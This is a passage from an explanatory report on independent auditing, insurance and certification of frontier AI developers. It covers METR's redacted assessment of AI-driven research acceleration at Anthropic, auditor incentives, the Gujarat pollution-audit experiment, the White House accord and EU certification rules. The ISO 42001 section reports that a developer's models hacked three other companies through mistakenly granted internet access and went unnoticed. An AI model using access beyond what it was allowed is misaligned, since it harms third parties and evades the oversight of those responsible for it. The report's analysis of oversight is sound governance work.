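| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lowest single estimate, 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

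The private data mattered to the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump but no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's latest unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

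Caution is still warranted because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and most real work is messier. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, also describes the estimate as the judgement of most of the METR staff involved, so it was apparently not unanimous.

Readers also have to trust evaluators about evidence they cannot see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

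One of METR's most worrying findings was that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so an outside expert who doubts the finding cannot check it, even though METR did nothing wrong.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give complete reports to a company's board, its executives and sometimes its regulators, and publish a redacted version. For Anthropic, it would matter a good deal whether the trustees who choose most of the directors had read the complete report. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

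### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research progress. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes the acceleration or only expects it.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the private version of its report said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

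Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but a reader would probably have concluded that the company was well below the threshold. Only an evaluator with both versions could have noticed the difference. This is probably the clearest benefit so far of giving METR access to private documents.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, based on her reading of the policy and the November assessment.

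On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic thus reached the same practical conclusion as Cotra without accepting that its July models had met the threshold. METR's work may have prompted the statement, but Anthropic was also nine days away from selling shares to the public and had legal reasons to be careful about what it left out.

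### METR's funding and freedom to publish

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data, and METR says other developers have given it similar help. METR's funding does not appear to depend on any one assessment. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

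METR depends on developers more for access than for money. In its report on four companies, it acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with them, and that this influenced how it designed the exercise, including the option to leave quietly.

METR's right to publish has become stronger. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under the arrangement it announced on 15 October, though it can still require some sensitive information to be redacted. For the November assessment, METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

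Anthropic had the right to suppress the whole October review but removed nothing from it. The November reviewers had better terms, yet Anthropic removed most of their best evidence. This is probably because the October reviewers had read one document about risk, while the November team had seen data on training and computing power that would be valuable to a competitor. As evaluators gain deeper access, they may be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

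Some critics think that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The newsletter writer SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has, and quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

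The November work partly answers this criticism. A small team with friends in the industry still found that Anthropic had publicly understated how fast its research was moving, and said so two weeks before the company went public. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. Unlike bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot dismiss, METR has no power to make Anthropic delay a model or continue giving it access.

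## Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, which is unusual. A company that needs an audit normally chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

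### When a false pass pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's safeguards don't work. If it reports this honestly, it may lose the client. If it passes the developer anyway, it keeps the client, but someone may find out later. Let q be the chance that an honest fail loses the client, and R the future fees from that client. Let p be the chance of exposure after a false pass, and L the penalty, including fines, lawsuits and lost business. On money alone, the auditor gains from a false pass when

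qR > pL

The result depends heavily on the numbers:

| Situation | q | R | p | L | Expected cost of an honest fail (qR) | Expected cost of a false pass (pL) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure is unlikely | 0.5 | $10m | 0.05 | $50m | $5m | $2.5m | False pass |
| Exposure is more likely | 0.5 | $10m | 0.2 | $50m | $5m | $10m | Honest fail |
| The developer can rarely drop its auditor | 0.1 | $10m | 0.05 | $50m | $1m | $2.5m | Honest fail |

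If failing a developer gives the auditor a 50% chance of losing that client, a false pass is more profitable until the chance of exposure reaches 10%. Reformers can therefore discourage false passes by making exposure more likely, raising the penalty, or making it harder for developers to punish auditors for bad news.

Many auditors would report honestly even at a loss, and some customers will pay more for a report from a strict firm. But an auditor that honestly fails one developer can lose more than that client's fees, because other developers may hear about it and choose another firm. In frontier AI, the chance that a dishonest report will be exposed is probably low, because much of the evidence is secret and a model with weak safeguards may run for years before anyone exploits them.

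### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its smoke and waste water. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

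In 2009 the researchers and the regulator began a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random to follow new rules, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
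2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat inspections are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

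Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare the two systems. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, probably because these drew less attention than very low ones.

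| Measure | Plant chose and paid | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules thus cut false passes by about 80%, though they did not end misreporting. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

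Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small violations.

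The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Two findings suggest that accuracy pay and back-checks may each have helped. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. The parts also support one another. Without back-checks, auditors could collect higher pay without doing accurate work. Even with back-checks, plants could still hire lenient auditors if auditors were not randomly assigned.

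Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also warned that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A fund could collect money from developers and pay auditors a fee that does not depend on what they find. The fee would have to cover a proper investigation, since underpaid auditors in Gujarat apparently skipped much of the work.

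Random assignment is more difficult in frontier AI, where only a handful of companies build the systems and few organisations could audit them well. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. METR's team spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for its November assessment, and bringing in a new team each year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work of this kind. Choosing at random among qualified auditors every three or four years would still prevent a developer from picking the most lenient one.

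Back-checks would work for only part of an AI audit. A second team could repeat a hacking test on a saved copy of the same model, or check whether the developer's monitors were running on a certain date. Auditors' pay could also depend on the accuracy of these findings. But nobody can measure the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe the way a second team can remeasure the particles in a factory's smoke. It would be a mistake to base pay on whether two auditors agree that a model is safe, because they may share blind spots and would have a reason to avoid an unusual conclusion.

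The small number of clients could help or hurt auditors' independence. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that in recent American experience this incentive has not been enough without regulation. A small market also gives each client more power over its auditor, since an auditor with three equal clients loses a third of its income if one leaves.

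Gujarat's regulator could also act on what auditors found. Honest reports on AI developers might change little if nobody can penalise a company for the problems an auditor finds.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

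- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also prevent models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
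- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

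The original text had no deadlines. After a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
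| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Each company hires its own auditor, so the accord follows the auditee-pays model. The auditor may start a month before any minimum standards exist to check against. Those standards are internal, so a company could set easy ones and truthfully announce that its auditor found it in compliance.

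Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a large team with access to its training records, another could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, and both could claim to have kept the same promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on qualifications, but the accord does omit all three.

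Few auditors have been named. Anthropic has already hired Accenture as an auditor, but *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the December meeting published in The Jerusalem Post, names no auditor for any of the six companies. It is unclear whether METR's unpaid work would count, because the September accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", while the December statement commits the companies to "hire an external auditor".

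None of the four Gujarat reforms appears in these commitments. A developer can replace an auditor that gives it a bad report, no second team repeats the work, and there is no legal penalty for a false pass. The board committee is the main safeguard, because the auditor can take bad news to directors as well as managers. The committee would be a stronger safeguard if it also chose the auditor, set the fee and decided whether to keep the auditor. Any of the six companies could arrange this before 31 December without a new law.

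### Other ways to appoint and pay

A law or an industry agreement could go further and take the choice, the payment or both away from the developer. The main proposals leave different kinds of pressure on the auditor:

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy alone | The developer | All developers, through a fund | The developer can still pick a lenient auditor |
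| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer or a fund | Politicians or companies may influence the regulator |
| Fixed term | The developer, at the start | The developer | Leniency may attract the next client |
| Philanthropic funding | The auditor and developer agree to work together | Donors | The developer can withdraw access |
| Mandatory liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | Insurers may lower their standards to win business |

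A levy works best when someone other than the developer also appoints the auditor. If the developer chooses, an auditor that gives it a failing result still risks losing its share of the fund, because the developer can choose a different firm next time. The researchers raised the money for the central pool in Gujarat, so the experiment provides no evidence on how willingly companies would pay such a levy.

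If a regulator assigns the auditor, the developer can't shop for a favourable verdict, but the regulator must itself be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a centre in that position assigned auditors, an administration could send a friendly one to a company it liked and a hostile one to a company it was fighting. A public draw from a list of qualified auditors would leave less room for favouritism, but someone would still have to decide who is on the list.

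A fixed term can be a maximum, which limits how much an auditor can earn from one client, or a guarantee that the client cannot dismiss the auditor early, which protects it after an unfavorable report. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. False reports were still common, because a lenient firm could easily find another plant. A single long term with no dismissal and no renewal would protect an AI auditor better, but it would also protect a lazy one, so there would have to be some way to remove an auditor for bad work.

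Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that come from jobs rather than fees. An auditor who hopes to join a developer next year could hurt their chances by writing a harsh report, even if a charity pays for the audit. A rule could make auditors wait, say, two years before working for a company they have audited, and make a company's former employees wait as long before auditing it. But the field has few experts, and many of them have worked for the leading developers, so the rule could exclude many of the people qualified to do audits. A ban that covered only people with a direct role in the audit would exclude fewer.

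Philanthropic funding already exists, and it lets METR criticise Anthropic without losing a fee. But a developer can still take away other valuable things, such as access, and R in the calculation can stand for those too. Donors also have their own priorities, and may pay generously for studies of catastrophic risk but much less for routine security checks. They can also stop giving. Philanthropy would therefore be a weak way to fund audits that the law required of every developer every year.

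### The case for insurers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects to plans for licensed private verifiers because developers would typically choose and pay them. It proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would stand to lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

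Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, buys $1 billion of insurance, and the true chance of a full claim is 2% a year. The insurer must charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If it believes a flattering report that puts the chance at 0.5%, it might charge only $5 million and would lose an average of $15 million a year. The insurer would therefore have good reason to spend a few million dollars on a strict auditor. That auditor would work for the insurer, so Larkfield could not dismiss it.

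Larkfield could look for a more lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay the claims. An auditor that wrongly passes a company often pays nothing unless somebody proves the auditor was careless or dishonest. Having to pay claims doesn't always keep insurers strict, because claims can arrive years after the premiums, and a manager who wants to win customers may underprice the risk in the meantime.

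Mandatory AI insurance is usually compared with mandatory car insurance. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) argues that it could guarantee victims some compensation, as car insurance does, and that lower premiums could reward developers that meet safety standards. Massachusetts was the first US state to require car insurance, in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

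Insurers have also improved safety directly. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recalls that they paid for the development of electrical safety standards and car crash ratings. They also priced the risk of nuclear accidents surprisingly well with very little data. By the 1970s, they expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly the right scale. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout works for a company that develops AI insurance, though he finished the research before joining.

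A common objection to insurance is that insured companies take more risks because someone else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout accepts this but argues that AI developers already have too little reason to be careful, because they are racing for an enormous market and would go bankrupt before compensating everyone harmed by a large enough disaster. An insurer that inspects a developer and raises its premium for recklessness could still give it more reason to be careful. Without inspections, the insurance would only protect the developer.

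### Thin data

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, and few such records exist for AI. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests in a standard framework for insurability, those on the largest possible loss, how often losses occur, and how much the insurer can find out. Insurers often cannot tell which models a customer uses or whether the safeguards the customer describes exist.

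Trout replies that every new risk starts without data, and that testing a live AI system is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant. Insurers could combine such tests with continuous monitoring, as cyber insurers have recently begun to do. He is more concerned that the technology changes so quickly that last year's losses may be little help in predicting losses from next year's model.

He also argues that rough prices would help, because premiums would still rise with the size of a developer's business and make the developer pay something for the risk it creates. That is true, but careful and careless developers of the same size would pay the same premium. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* similarly argues that insurers who cannot model the risks accurately cannot effectively reward good behaviour.

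Insurers would still need auditors to find out whether a developer's monitors work, and today's evaluators would be the obvious people to ask. This is partly why CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers. The main change would be that the auditor's client could lose money if the auditor wrongly passed a developer.

### Catastrophes too large to insure

An insurer never loses more than the amount it has agreed to cover, or the capital it has. If Larkfield's policy pays up to $1 billion, a $1 billion accident and a $1 trillion accident cost the insurer the same, so it has no extra reason to prevent harm beyond the first billion dollars. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay.

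The cover available now is much smaller. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS, and OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million in total. Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. Insurers usually spread risk by covering customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. Because many businesses rely on the same few AI models, insurers worry that one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

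Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that AI developers would own together. Each developer would pay for the others' disasters and would therefore want them to be careful. No single company would control the board, but the developers would collectively own their overseer and might all prefer low premiums and modest safety rules. Trout suggests that if the industry did not form a mutual, the government could require cover and make insurers provide it through a joint company. The government could also pay for losses above a certain level, as the United States does for terrorism, and charge for the protection.

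AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them for taking the risk. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the fund would use their money to cover losses. Regulators could require developers to have such bonds before granting a licence. This would bring in more capital, and because the money would already be in the fund, a bankruptcy couldn't prevent payment. But investors can lose only what they put in, so they too would have no financial reason to care about losses beyond that amount.

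### Insurers leaving the market

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS reports that state commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

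A large disaster could make this worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped offering terrorism cover or sharply limited it. Banks often wouldn't lend without that cover, so major construction projects stopped until the government stepped in.

If the law required AI insurance and nobody sold it, developers would have to stop work unless the government relaxed the rule. Some people would welcome a halt, arguing that a company unable to find an insurer should not be building the system. But insurers also refuse business for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of capital after a hurricane, and a government under pressure from the industry would probably relax the rule before developers had to stop.

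Large companies can also avoid outside insurers by setting up a subsidiary to insure themselves, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. A developer that met a legal requirement to carry insurance this way would again be choosing and paying its own checker, so the law would have to require an outside insurer.

Even an outside insurer wants to reduce claims, which does not always reduce harm. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. As a result, the company learned less about how to prevent another attack. An AI insurance law would need to require developers to report incidents, because insurers could otherwise have a financial reason to keep those incidents quiet.

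## Certification and licensed private verifiers

Insurers, customers and judges rarely read a full audit. They usually want a short answer from someone they trust, which a certificate provides. The certificate's value depends on the assessment behind it and on what the law allows its holder to do.

### How a certifier produces a certificate

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, sells software that ranks job applicants, and wants a certificate for it. The process has six steps:

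1. Somebody writes a standard. It might set a limit on how differently the software may rank equally qualified men and women.
2. Larkfield collects evidence that it meets the standard, such as test results, design documents and records of complaints.
3. The certifier assesses the evidence, and ideally runs tests of its own.
4. A person at the certifier who took no part in the assessment decides whether to issue the certificate.
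5. The certifier comes back, often once a year, to see whether Larkfield still complies. Certifiers call this surveillance.
6. If Larkfield no longer complies, the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate.

A weak standard undermines every later step of certification. Withdrawing a certificate is probably the hardest step for the certifier, because it upsets a client and may mean admitting a mistake.

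Certificates vary widely in legal effect. Some are required before a developer can sell its product. Others help the developer defend itself in court, or only improve its reputation. Larkfield gains far more from a certificate that lets it sell its product than from one that only improves its reputation, so it also has more reason to look for a lenient certifier when the certificate is required.

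### Who assesses high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers to certify high-risk AI systems before selling them in the EU. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or border control, or is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval. The developer must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies with the Act, and attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles.

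Only some of these assessments involve an outsider. Article 43 of the Act divides them up as follows, and the dates are those that the EU set when it amended the Act in 2026:

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face or emotion recognition, that fully follow official EU standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | 2 December 2027 |
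| Biometric systems that don't fully follow such standards, or for which none exist | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever that law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

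Larkfield's hiring software falls in the third row. Larkfield would check its own quality management system and technical documents, and could then attach the CE mark without any outsider having tested the product. National authorities can investigate later, but they would need a reason to look at Larkfield rather than at thousands of other companies. The developer also makes the initial decision about whether a system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules because it does only a narrow, minor task. Larkfield could not use this exemption, because software that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

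A notified body examines the developer's quality management system and the AI system's technical documents. It can demand the data the developer used for training and testing, run its own tests if the developer's are not good enough, and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. Its certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products. For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority does this work instead.

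A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the developer described in advance and the first assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications. This is reasonable for small adjustments, but it gives the developer a reason to describe future changes as broadly as the assessor will accept.

The original deadlines were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The EU postponed them largely because the technical standards were late, which left developers and notified bodies without agreed criteria for assessing compliance. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay also gives developers more time to bring products to market under the old rules.

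None of this applies to a general-purpose model itself. GPT-6, for example, does not need a certificate from a notified body, and the European Commission supervises its developer directly.

### The breast implants that passed inspection

Notified bodies had a well-documented failure long before the AI Act. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Its notified body, the large German certification firm TÜV Rheinland, checked the implants' design file and PIP's quality system. The file described a medical-grade gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone not approved for use in the body.

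TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit. According to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice, it never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested in that period. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Around 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

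TÜV Rheinland had checked a design that PIP was not using. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved gel. An inspector could have compared the amount of approved gel PIP had bought with the number of implants it had sold.

A French court sent Mas to prison for fraud, but courts found it much harder to settle whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, should pay compensation. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the question of compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2020 the same German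 court accepted that patients could, in principle, sue a notified body. In 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light, an appeal court in Paris held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence towards many of the women.

The EU changed the inspections before the courts settled the claims. In 2013 the Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test samples. The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, wrote this into law. Notified bodies must now audit the makers of higher-risk devices every year and make at least one surprise visit every five years. The EU also tightened its requirements for the notified bodies themselves. Europe had about 80 of them for medical devices at the time of the scandal, but only about 20 had approval under the new rules when these took effect. Manufacturers then had to wait so long for certificates that in 2023 the EU extended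 its deadlines to avoid shortages of devices.

An AI developer could swap products even more easily than PIP did, by giving the assessor a cautious version of its model and selling a cheaper or less restricted one. The assessor could catch this with an unannounced check that compares digital fingerprints of the model it tested and the model customers are using. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits and permits extra tests during them, but its audit procedure does not expressly require unannounced visits.

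### Certificates for a management system

Outside the EU's compulsory system, the certificate AI companies most often advertise is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. A company must assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility for them, carry out internal audits, and correct the problems it finds.

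The certifier reads the company's documents and then checks, through interviews and samples of records, whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it can leave out some of the standard's controls if it explains why.

The certificate covers only this management system, not the safety of any model. The standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give to someone making a biological weapon. A developer whose model often misbehaved could pass if it had sound procedures for recording the misbehaviour and deciding what to do about it.

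In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. In summer 2026, it disclosed that its models had hacked three other companies some months earlier, using internet access that a contractor had mistakenly given to a test environment. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that nobody detected this at the time, and that Anthropic found it only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. A customer who took the certificate to mean that somebody was checking the models' behaviour would have been wrong. The break-ins don't prove that Schellman did poor work, though, because a well-managed company can still have accidents.

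A certificate also has modest legal effect. It may help a developer win contracts with cautious customers, but it does not establish that a product complies with the EU's AI Act. European standards bodies have been writing separate standards for that law.

### Utah's AI prescriber and the arithmetic of staged approval

Assessing procedures is one approach. Another is to let a system work under close supervision and relax the supervision as good results accumulate. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how the oversight loosens:

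| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every prescription afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

Suppose the physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of n cases in a row without a serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is close to 3/n:

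- After 100 clean cases, the bound is about 3%.
- After 500 clean cases, it is about 0.6%.

In other words, if the AI made serious errors in more than 3% of cases, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. An AI with an error rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without a serious error. Even at the second bound, a rate of 0.6%, an AI that treated 10,000 patients would make about 60 serious errors.

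The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every serious error, that later patients resemble the earlier ones, and that the AI stays the same. The last assumption is the weakest for AI. If the company replaced its model after patient 400, the next 100 cases without a serious error would be the only direct evidence about the new model, and the upper bound on its serious error rate would be 3% rather than 0.6%. A careful regulator would restart the count after any update that could change what the AI prescribes.

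Staged approval suits a product like acne cream because mistakes are usually mild, doctors can recognise them, and there are many patients. It works badly for catastrophic risks, because showing this way that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a million uses would take about three million uses without one, and a single failure could be intolerable. Certifiers of frontier AI therefore have to rely much more on indirect evidence, such as tests of what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold.

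### Regulatory markets and the Fathom model

That kind of evidence changes quickly, and legislators find it hard to write rules for it. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed what she calls regulatory markets. The government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, which work out how to measure them. Developers must pay one of these regulators for oversight, and the government holds the regulators to account.

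The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a related scheme, which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, turned it into a model law, according to AI Frontiers. The private bodies in these schemes are usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Hadfield's original proposal makes oversight compulsory, whereas Fathom's makes it voluntary and offers developers benefits for taking part. At a panel transcribed by Digital Watch, Fathom's Shana Mansbach named three: clearer liability, easier access to insurance, and an advantage with buyers such as school superintendents, who cannot test AI products themselves. The government would set goals such as child safety, data privacy and human control, and an independent verification organization (IVO) would test whether a product met them.

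The liability benefit is a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer took proper care. Suppose a man follows dangerous medical advice from a Larkfield chatbot and sues. If Larkfield is certified, the court assumes that the company was careful, and the man must produce evidence to overturn that assumption, such as evidence that Larkfield hid complaints from the IVO. A complete legal shield would end his case regardless of his evidence.

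At the same panel, Hiroki Hibuka, a professor at Kyoto University who helped draft Japan's non-binding AI rules, doubted that executives would pay for verification without a clear economic gain. He suggested that governments could create one by buying only verified AI. This would leave victims' rights unchanged, but it would have less effect on developers that sell little to governments.

### What the states have done

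California considered the strongest legal protection in SB 813, a bill that Fathom supported. It would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. The quality of those standards would have mattered a great deal, because an injured person could have lost a claim under a rule that legislators had not written.

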